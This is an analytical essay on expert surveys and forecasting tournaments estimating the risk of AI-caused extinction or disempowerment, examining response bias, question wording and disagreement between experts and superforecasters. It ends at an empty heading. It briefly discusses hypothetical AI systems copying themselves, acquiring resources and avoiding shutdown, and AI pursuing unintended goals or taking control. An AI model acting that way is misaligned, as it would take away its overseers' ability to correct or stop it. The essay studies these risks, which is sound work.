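Most people who publish machine-learning research are neither rationalists nor effective altruists, so their answers help show whether high estimates of catastrophic risk are confined to those communities. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research project led by Katja Grace, has asked these researchers about the risk four times since 2016 in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI).

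AI Impacts has close ties to both communities. Open Philanthropy has funded it, and in 2022 Grace sent some of the survey invitations under the name of MIRI or of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Insiders write the questions for a survey answered mostly by outsiders, so its methods deserve a close look.

### How the survey works

In 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey, and 2,778 took part. It wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find among recent authors at five large AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR). AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". An email about human extinction would have drawn replies from people who already worried about it. AI Impacts also paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders to encourage people with no special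 interest to take part.

Each respondent gets a random selection of questions and, also at random, one of three versions of the question about catastrophe. The general version asks for the probability that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asks about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds a 100-year limit to the general version. Overall, 95% of respondents answered one of the three. Some critics thought most had skipped the subject because only about a quarter saw the 100-year version.

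Every respondent also gets a question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They give a probability for each of five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

### From 5% to 10%

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, in which the median researcher gave the extremely bad outcome a 5% probability and the extremely good one 20%. These researchers mostly did not share the communities' views. Only 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was more than 60% likely to be broadly correct, and half gave it 40% or less.

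The median answer in the 2023 survey was 5% for both this question and the general question about extinction or disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that 68% still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was now 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions together, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

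The doubling of the median probably reflects a small change of opinion, since the mean rose by only two points, from 16.2%. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% for years and then jump. If 49 out of 100 people say 10% and the other 51 say 5%, the median is 5%. If two people then move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers already gave at least 10%, depending on the version of the question.

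The rise is in the direction you would expect if researchers were responding to better AI systems. They also brought forward the date by which they saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task, from 2047 to 2042. But AI Impacts did not track the same people between surveys, and fewer of those it invited replied in 2024, so part of the change could come from who answered. The answers were published 21 months after they were collected, and they don't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

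### Researchers who had hardly thought about it

ESPAI asks people how much thought they have given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, but not whether they are effective altruists or read LessWrong. The lowest of the five possible answers is "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this"), followed by "a little", for people who have discussed the subject a few times. The highest is "a great deal", for people with a particular interest in the subject, and only about 10% of respondents chose it in 2023.

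Among respondents who answered "very little" or "a little", AI Impacts found a median probability of extinction or disempowerment of 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Someone who had spent years around either community would be unlikely to give either answer. A researcher can therefore arrive at 5% without joining the communities, and worried insiders rushing to fill in the survey can't explain the 5% median.

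The same result makes it harder to treat the 5% as a considered judgment. Someone who can't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines hasn't weighed the evidence about them, and may have taken the number from the news or from a feeling that zero would be arrogant. Most respondents must also have heard the scientists' public warnings in spring 2023, but those can't fully explain the 5%, since the median was the same in 2016. The comparison therefore doesn't show that separate people examined the same facts and agreed.

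The median estimate describes only the middle of the group. Two groups can share a median of 5% while one has many more people at 40%, and people at AI companies stand out for estimates that high. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

Portfolio does not split the 2024 answers by how much respondents had already thought about the subject. That split would help explain the rise to 10%. If researchers who had thought little about the subject also gave higher estimates, the communities' arguments would be an unlikely cause. A rise only among the most interested researchers could reflect either the communities' influence or closer attention to the evidence.

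### The people who didn't reply

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey, and about 10% did in 2024. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader objected that the many AI researchers who aren't very concerned about risk may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently from those who took it.

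Grace has replied by citing an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but an expected rate of about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. This shows that ESPAI's response rate is normal, though its results could still be biased. Her evidence about how people behaved is more useful. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few of them can have quit over the questions about extinction. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, of which only the third mentions extinction.

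She also checked whether her organisation's reputation was attracting worried people. In 2022, invitations sent under different names and logos got similar response rates, although she says this wasn't a careful experiment. In 2024, four respondents mentioned her by name in their comments. Some of the imbalances she found would make the survey's estimates too low. For example, people who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of catastrophe.

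None of this rules out bias. If 10% of people reply and half of them are worried, then as a matter of pure arithmetic the worried share of everyone invited could be anything from 5% to 95%. A better approach is to ask how much keener to reply the worried researchers would have to be. Suppose they are k times as likely to respond as the others. Then

odds among respondents = k × odds among everyone invited

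where the odds are the worried share divided by the rest. In the 2024 survey 51% gave at least 10%, so the odds were 51/49, or about 1.04. If the true share was only 35%, the odds among everyone invited were 35/65, or 0.54, and k must have been about 1.9. People who find the future of AI fascinating might well be both more worried and more willing to fill in a survey about it, so a k of nearly two is possible. The comparison by prior thought counts against it, because the least interested respondents gave the same median as the rest.

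For the true share to be as low as 10%, researchers with these estimates would have to have been more than nine times as likely to respond to the survey as other researchers. It is very hard to see how an email that didn't mention risk could have caused such a large difference. ESPAI may overstate how common these estimates are among AI researchers, but not by enough to make them rare.

### Whether 5% means 5%

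The researchers' answers depend a good deal on the wording of the questions. In 2023 the version that specified human inability to control AI had a median answer of 10%, while the general version had a median of 5%. Loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the two medians can't both be right. Perhaps people found a catastrophe easier to believe in when the question included a mechanism, which in this case was the one rationalists have spent twenty years describing.

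Answers to the survey's questions about dates depend even more on wording. Grace and colleagues found that researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable and says people should treat them as rough estimates. When answers are this sensitive to wording, the difference between 5% and 10% estimates of the risk means very little. The survey is better evidence that many researchers do not consider the risk negligible.

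A more serious objection is that people who are new to probabilities may say 5% when they mean "very unlikely". In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues showed one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than estimates given with the usual wording.

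Grace points out that someone who puts the chance at 0.0001% and wants to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also asks what the objection implies about people who answered 10% or 50%. Both replies are good, and the second is especially strong for the 26% of researchers who gave at least 25% in 2024, since nobody uses 25% to mean "practically never". But someone who answers 5% may have no definite belief to round, and may just mean "small, but not nothing".

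Her other reply is less convincing. She argues that if 5% were a slip, people who had thought more about the subject would have given lower numbers, but they gave similar or higher ones. However, someone who decides early on that the danger is silly has no reason to keep thinking about it, so the people who have thought a lot about AI catastrophe are partly those who found it plausible at the start.

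### What the questions leave out

Many newspapers reported that the 2023 survey found a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, which Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputes. The survey question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. AI Impacts concedes that respondents may have assigned only a small part of their probability to extinction. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in the comments, and Grace's impression is that AI researchers more often worry about things other than extinction.

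The 2024 answers support her. According to Portfolio, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said so of a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. A separate survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with ESPAI, because a person can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. But unlike the communities, most of these researchers evidently don't organise their thinking about AI around a takeover.

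The source of AI Impacts' funding probably affects its questions more than the answers it gets. Grace argues that funding for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that it would be odd to spend $100,000 paying respondents to reduce a bias, then reintroduce it for the funders' sake. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of rigging, and AI Impacts also publishes its questions and has released code for reanalysing the 2023 data. But it asks everyone for a probability of extinction because people in its circle think the question is important, so it records estimates from researchers who would never have raised the subject.

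### Too few people from the leading companies

ESPAI finds its respondents through published papers, and the companies that build the most advanced systems publish less than they used to. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts itself expects staff of those companies to be under-represented. In 2023 academics and people in industry both had medians of at least 5%, but "industry" includes researchers who publish while working at banks or car makers, so its median is weak evidence of what staff at OpenAI or Anthropic think.

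The gap is almost an advantage for finding out what outsiders think, but it means that nobody can take ESPAI's 10% as the typical estimate of the people building frontier models. Insiders' public statements don't fill the gap. In autumn 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, released interviews with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams are over-represented.

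### A poll from October 2026

More recent figures for researchers come from a much smaller survey. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop frontier development. He took this as a sign that unease was "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". His figure matches a poll by the technology site Cybernews, which questioned 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October. In that poll, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

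Researchers in this poll gave estimates of catastrophic risk similar to ESPAI's. More than four in ten put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Asked about the biggest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose effects on society such as the concentration of power, and only 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend.

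The published breakdown covers the respondents' regions and research fields, but not their employers or any ties to effective altruism or the rationalists. Readers can't tell whether the worried respondents were campaigners or knew any, so the poll doesn't support Sandle's conclusion about who is uneasy. Even if Cybernews had drawn the names at random, a result of 40% from 103 people could be off by nine or ten points by chance.

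### How a quarter of the field becomes most of a team

A rough calculation from the 2024 answers shows how selection alone could make a safety team more worried than the field it recruits from. Suppose 20,000 researchers answer as ESPAI's respondents did. About 5,200 of them (26%) put the risk at 25% or more, and the other 14,800 put it lower. If one in a hundred of the first group joins a safety team, but only one in a thousand of the second, the team has 52 members from the first group and about 15 from the second. About 78% of the team then puts the risk at 25% or more, even though nobody changed their estimate and 99% of the first group did not join.

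The calculation is the same as for survey responses, with joining a team in place of replying to an email. If p is the share of the field with high estimates and they are k times as likely as others to join, their share of the team is

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

| How much likelier the worried are to join (k) | Share of the team at 25% or more |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 30 | 91% |

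Once k passes about 2.8, more than half of the team gives at least 25%, so the team's median is at least 25%. The safety leaders who answered a survey at their 2026 summit also had a median of 25%. A threefold difference is modest for a career choice. People who think a disease is deadly, for example, are surely more than three times as likely as others to make a career of studying it.

Selection can be strong even when joining takes only an afternoon. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked before a discussion of AI risk began, gave an average answer of 50.5% to a question close to ESPAI's general one. The average among researchers in 2023 was 16.2%. Who chose to attend explains only part of the gap, because the Harvard question was worded slightly differently and offered ranges to choose from, and two years of AI progress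 separated the surveys.

The calculation for the safety team shows only that selection could have produced the team's high estimates. It assumes that people had settled on an estimate before they joined, but many safety researchers enter the field as students who may not have had one. Social influence could produce the same result. Suppose an employer hires 100 researchers without regard to their views, so that 26 of them put the risk at 25% or more. If colleagues then persuade 52 of the other 74, a survey of the team will again find 78 at or above 25%.

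## Forecasting tournaments: the same evidence, different estimates

The researchers who answered ESPAI gave their estimates alone, without having to defend them. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Philip Tetlock helped found, had 169 people argue with one another, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on threats to humanity. If practitioners are worried mainly because of the evidence, careful outsiders who study the same evidence should reach similar estimates.

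### How the tournament worked

The institute called the event the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes its stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of debate. Finally, everyone saw what the other groups had said and could revise one last time. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

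Some of the experts were well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories and universities, while others were graduate students with a background in synthetic biology or think-tank staff who studied existential risk in general.

The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. It could not reward a correct forecast of extinction by 2100, so for the long-range questions it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method known as reciprocal scoring. If you have to predict the answer of a panel of good forecasters whom you can't contact, and they are trying to predict yours, the sensible strategy is usually to estimate the truth as well as you can and assume they will do the same. In an earlier experiment on questions with known answers, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts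 about as accurate as ordinary scoring did. But participants who think everyone else shares a mistake can expect to earn more by predicting the mistake than by avoiding it.

"Catastrophe" in the XPT meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. These were the median answers about AI:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
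| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |

The experts also gave higher estimates of the total risk from all causes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert estimated a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster estimated 9% and 1%.

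A superforecaster who answered 0.38% may still have taken the danger seriously. When the organisers asked people how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Who had been to a meetup

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters told the institute they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Readers of the results soon suggested that this explained the gap in their estimates, which is arithmetically possible. If AI experts attended at the same rate as the other experts, 42 out of 100 would have been to a meetup. If all 42 put the risk of extinction at 3% or more, only eight of the other 58 would have to do the same for the median to reach 3%, even if the remaining 50 all agreed with the median superforecaster.

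The same percentages are also consistent with meetup attendance having no effect on anyone's estimate. To find out whether it had an effect, one would need to compare attenders with non-attenders within each group, but the institute's headline results divide people by expertise instead. Attendance is also a crude measure of contact with the movement, since it includes people who went once with a friend.

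Working among effective altruists doesn't always make people side with the worried experts. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters' lower figures when he used the XPT's forecasts to study the dangers of biotechnology, although he was a research fellow at Open Philanthropy at the time.

The estimates for nuclear war are also evidence against the simple explanation that experts copied effective altruists. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* contains the movement's best-known risk estimates, put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about 0.1%. The XPT's nuclear experts put the risk of extinction alone at 0.55% by 2100, more than five times as high, as a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out. The superforecasters put it at 0.074%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but the experts' estimate of extinction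 was seven or eight times the superforecasters' for both AI and nuclear war.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. This looks like a difference in how fragile people think the world is, which may predate the tournament. Selection into expertise could also explain the pattern, since someone who thinks a danger is exaggerated is unlikely to spend a career studying it. Selection continued during the tournament, when 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone.

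### Why months of argument changed so little

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although anyone who could persuade people could earn money.

Some participants gave mundane reasons for this. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the details of his own forecast. Most of his dozen teammates were anonymous. Another had wanted to set up calls because he couldn't remember ever changing his mind in a slow comment thread.

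Even a perfect discussion might have left much of the gap in place, because the two groups started with different priors. Bayes' rule is simplest when you write probabilities as odds:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

People can agree completely about what each new fact means and still disagree about the risk. The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely you are to see it if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Suppose an expert at 3% (odds of about 0.031) and a superforecaster at 0.38% (odds of about 0.0038) both see an alarming test result and agree that its strength is 10. Each multiplies their odds by 10, which moves the expert to 24% and the superforecaster to 3.7%. Their odds are still about eight times apart, but the gap in percentage points has grown from under 3 to about 20.

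The XPT participants could also learn from each other's estimates. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideally rational people with the same prior can't go on disagreeing once each knows what the other thinks and knows that this is mutual, because the other's estimate is itself evidence. The participants saw one another's estimates and did not converge, so either their priors differed or they were not treating the other side's opinion as good evidence.

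Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that people look for evidence confirming what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will prove them wrong. As support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but fairly ordinary short-range ones. This pattern is suggestive, but people who sincerely expect the danger to arrive after 2040 would forecast the same way.

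They also found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried the other participants were. If nearly everyone you talk to about AI thinks it might end the world, you will probably assume that the view is more common among thoughtful people than it is. If you then defer to that imagined consensus, you will raise your own estimate without having learned anything about AI.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

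Scott Alexander suggested in response to the XPT results that many participants had hardly encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, which also covered a dozen other questions, wasn't enough to absorb it. Peter McCluskey, a participant, faulted his own side. He wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent progress in AI was hype, and he wasn't ready to explain why he disagreed.

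The institute therefore ran a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers chose 11 people for each side. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and explained their reasons well. For the concerned group, the researchers wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The study can therefore show how effective altruists' preferred advocates fared against sceptics, but it provides little evidence about people who became worried without contact with the movement.

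The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group. They read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century and attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view.

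Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined more narrowly than most people who discuss p(doom) do. The definition covered extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. It excluded a future in which AI permanently rules over billions of living humans.

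The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4, so they would presumably have lowered their estimates without the study. Only one of the six credited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, which is something a debate can teach.

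The smallest estimates were very loosely held. The lowest figure among the sceptics was one in a billion (0.0000001%) at the start and one in a million at the end, a thousandfold rise that made no visible difference to the group's median.

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was not the main reason the two sides disagreed. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other side had given for itself. But participants could list an argument without appreciating its strength, and some still complained that the other group had misunderstood them. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said he saw no evidence that people would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours on the subject instead of 50 to 100.

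### Questions that could change their minds

Participants spent much of the study looking for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of them.

One of the best questions was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at about 1%, and said it would raise their median estimate of catastrophic risk from 0.1% to 1%. If there were no such finding by then, the concerned group would become less worried, because several years would have passed without AI showing an ability they predict.

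Yet even learning the answer to this question would close only about a twentieth of the gap on average. The typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant was 22.7 percentage points apart. The researchers averaged the gap over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each person thought each answer was, and found an expected gap of about 21.5 points.

Part of the reason is that someone with a very low estimate can't expect to change it much, though events may still surprise them. If a sceptic at 0.1% thought there was more than a one-in-ten chance of seeing evidence that would take them above 1%, their estimate would already have to be above 0.1%, because a tenth of 1% is 0.1%.

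The groups also differed on which questions mattered most to their estimates. The concerned group's were mostly about progress in alignment research, but also about whether major powers would go to war, which might set off a rush to build AI. The sceptics' were about lethal technologies and actual cases of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic growth from AI and progress in many of its capabilities were weak cruxes, though they are often debated.

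Both groups would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people expect friends whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only for a good reason, though they acknowledge that plain deference could also explain it. This seems a reasonable way to use other people's judgment, but when everyone in a group does it, each member treats the others' unchanged views as a sign that nothing important has happened, while the others do the same.

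### 2045 or 2450

The two sides hardly disagreed on some large questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. When the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

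Much of the disagreement was about timing. The researchers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The XPT had already shown a similar pattern. For extinction by 2030, its AI experts' probability was 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio fell to 37 for extinction by 2050 and to eight for extinction by 2100.

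But timing doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Both groups expected extremely capable AI by 2100. Asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before then, the concerned group gave a median estimate of 32% and the sceptics gave 1%.

The two groups still had different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be very hard. They distrusted arguments with many steps, because each step can fail, and wanted to see real systems do something dangerous. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived, and gave more weight to chains of theoretical reasoning. One concerned participant answered the objection about many steps by arguing that survival also requires many things to go right.

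These are the shared frameworks described in the first section, and 80 hours of discussion did not dislodge them. Rationalists have taught the comparison with other species for two decades, so a person who starts from it has quite possibly learned it from them. One sceptic complained that the other team spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". But nine of the 11 sceptics also shared a background, having earned their reputations in forecasting.

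### Who was right about the next three years

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the XPT's 172 forecasting questions, counting each date as a separate question. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so.

| What happened | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
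|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts had given these four outcomes a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. All four followed from language models improving faster than people expected, so they don't count as four separate successes for the experts.

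The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. They were different experts from those who forecast AI, so this isn't evidence that any one person always expects rapid change. But both groups of experts expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, which led to smaller errors on AI and larger ones on green technology. Across all the questions that could be checked, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

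The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's accuracy from 2022 to 2025 with their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction, and found correlations close to zero. This accuracy record therefore gives no reason to trust one side's p(doom) over the other's.

The surprises in AI should still have raised the superforecasters' estimates somewhat, since they had expected slow progress. In a survey at the end of the XPT, they put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.2%, and at about 1% if AGI or something similarly transformative arrived by 2070. Even the higher estimate is well below the experts' 3%.

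### The superforecasters' own habits

Superforecasters also resemble one another, so they may not be a neutral panel. They became superforecasters by answering questions that mostly resolved within two years. In one long comparison of superforecasters with other competitors, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Over such a short time, the best guess is usually that little will change. In the XPT, a simple rule that predicted no change outperformed individual forecasters on the short-range questions.

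Tournaments of this kind favour people who expect continuity and train them to expect more of it. This habit works very well for most questions but could mislead forecasters about a technology that might depart from past trends. Superforecasters who share it will tend to make the same mistakes, as they did about AI between 2022 and 2025. By the formula for correlated judgments, 80 superforecasters may provide only as much information as a handful of independent ones, and the same may be true of 80 safety researchers.

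Other forecasters with strong records have given higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement cited Samotsvety, a team that had performed very well in forecasting competitions, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, but warned that his few examples were confounded by community ties. The low estimate from the XPT's superforecasters thus seems to reflect that group's training and starting assumptions as well as its forecasting skill.

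### 5% or one in 15 million

The institute ran the experiment comparing answer formats as part of a survey of the public alongside the XPT. The median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% when respondents used the usual percentages and one in 15 million, nearly a million times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X".

The people who answered "1 in X" had also seen examples of rare events, so the experiment changed two things. The examples may have shown them that they could give much smaller numbers, or may just have pulled their answers down. One reader of the results proposed separating these effects by giving people examples of both likely and unlikely events in each format.

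Researchers don't know how much the new format affects experts' estimates. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, guessed that it would affect experts less than the public because most had settled views before the tournament, and said that superforecasters had more practice with probabilities. Nobody had tested this. A reader replied that the guess could be right and the effect could still matter a great deal. If the new format lowered experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000 and superforecasters' by 1,000, both groups would be far less sensitive to it than the public, but the experts' 3% estimate in the XPT would become one in 330,000.

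That seems much too large an effect for people who have thought carefully about their numbers. The sceptic who answered one in a billion managed to express it as a percentage, and it is hard to believe that someone at 25% would have said one in 40,000 if the form had been different. The effect is more plausible for people at 1% or below, because few percentages between there and zero come naturally to mind. In Rodriguez and Harris' interview, Karger conceded in 2024 that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The exact ratio between 3% and 0.38% therefore deserves less attention than the fact that the two groups were so far apart when answering in the same format.

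### LEAP in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate for slow AI progress up to 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and another for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

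| Median expert's estimate | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% will probably be quoted as another p(doom), but it describes a different event, the death of a tenth of humanity. That would be the worst disaster in history, killing more than 800 million people, but more than seven billion could survive and rebuild. In the XPT, AI experts thought extinction was about a quarter as likely as a catastrophe on this scale, and superforecasters thought it was less than a fifth as likely. If the same ratios held in LEAP, the 10% would correspond to a 2% or 3% chance of extinction. Unlike ESPAI's question, LEAP's also excludes a future in which people permanently lose control to AI but hardly anyone dies.

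The 10% also applies only if progress is rapid. Someone who accepted both of the median expert's figures for 2100, gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance and for simplicity treated everything else as slow would arrive at

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

In 2022, the XPT's AI experts gave 12% for nearly the same outcome, without any assumption about speed. LEAP's experts are therefore less worried than the XPT's, even though AI has advanced faster than either group in the XPT expected. But LEAP asked different people, and the XPT recruited heavily among effective altruists, so the change in respondents could explain the entire drop.

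The experts who expected rapid progress to be more dangerous mostly reasoned that governments and society would have less time to adapt. Some others expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Although the superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction, they thought such smaller disasters were likely. Their median chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

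## What safety leaders estimate, and whom they defer to

People who lead AI safety organisations tend to give much higher estimates of the probability of catastrophe than forecasters do. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for such leaders, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to make their answers public gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. The full range was 5% to 95%, and the lowest answer was the same as the median among machine-learning researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

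The summit's question didn't mention AI, so the 25% covers every cause of extinction or disempowerment. Most respondents presumably had AI in mind, but one said that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Respondents also read "disempowerment" in different ways. One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, but said it might not be bad. Another didn't count a future in which people deliberately hand over control to successors who keep many human values.

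The summit's attendees agreed much more closely about dates than about risk. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and asked for the year by which it was as likely as not to exist. Half of the attendees gave a year between 2031 and 2036. Those who expected AGI sooner gave somewhat higher estimates of risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences over dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. By contrast, the sceptics and worried people whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together in 2023 disagreed a great deal about timing as well as risk.

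### Who was invited

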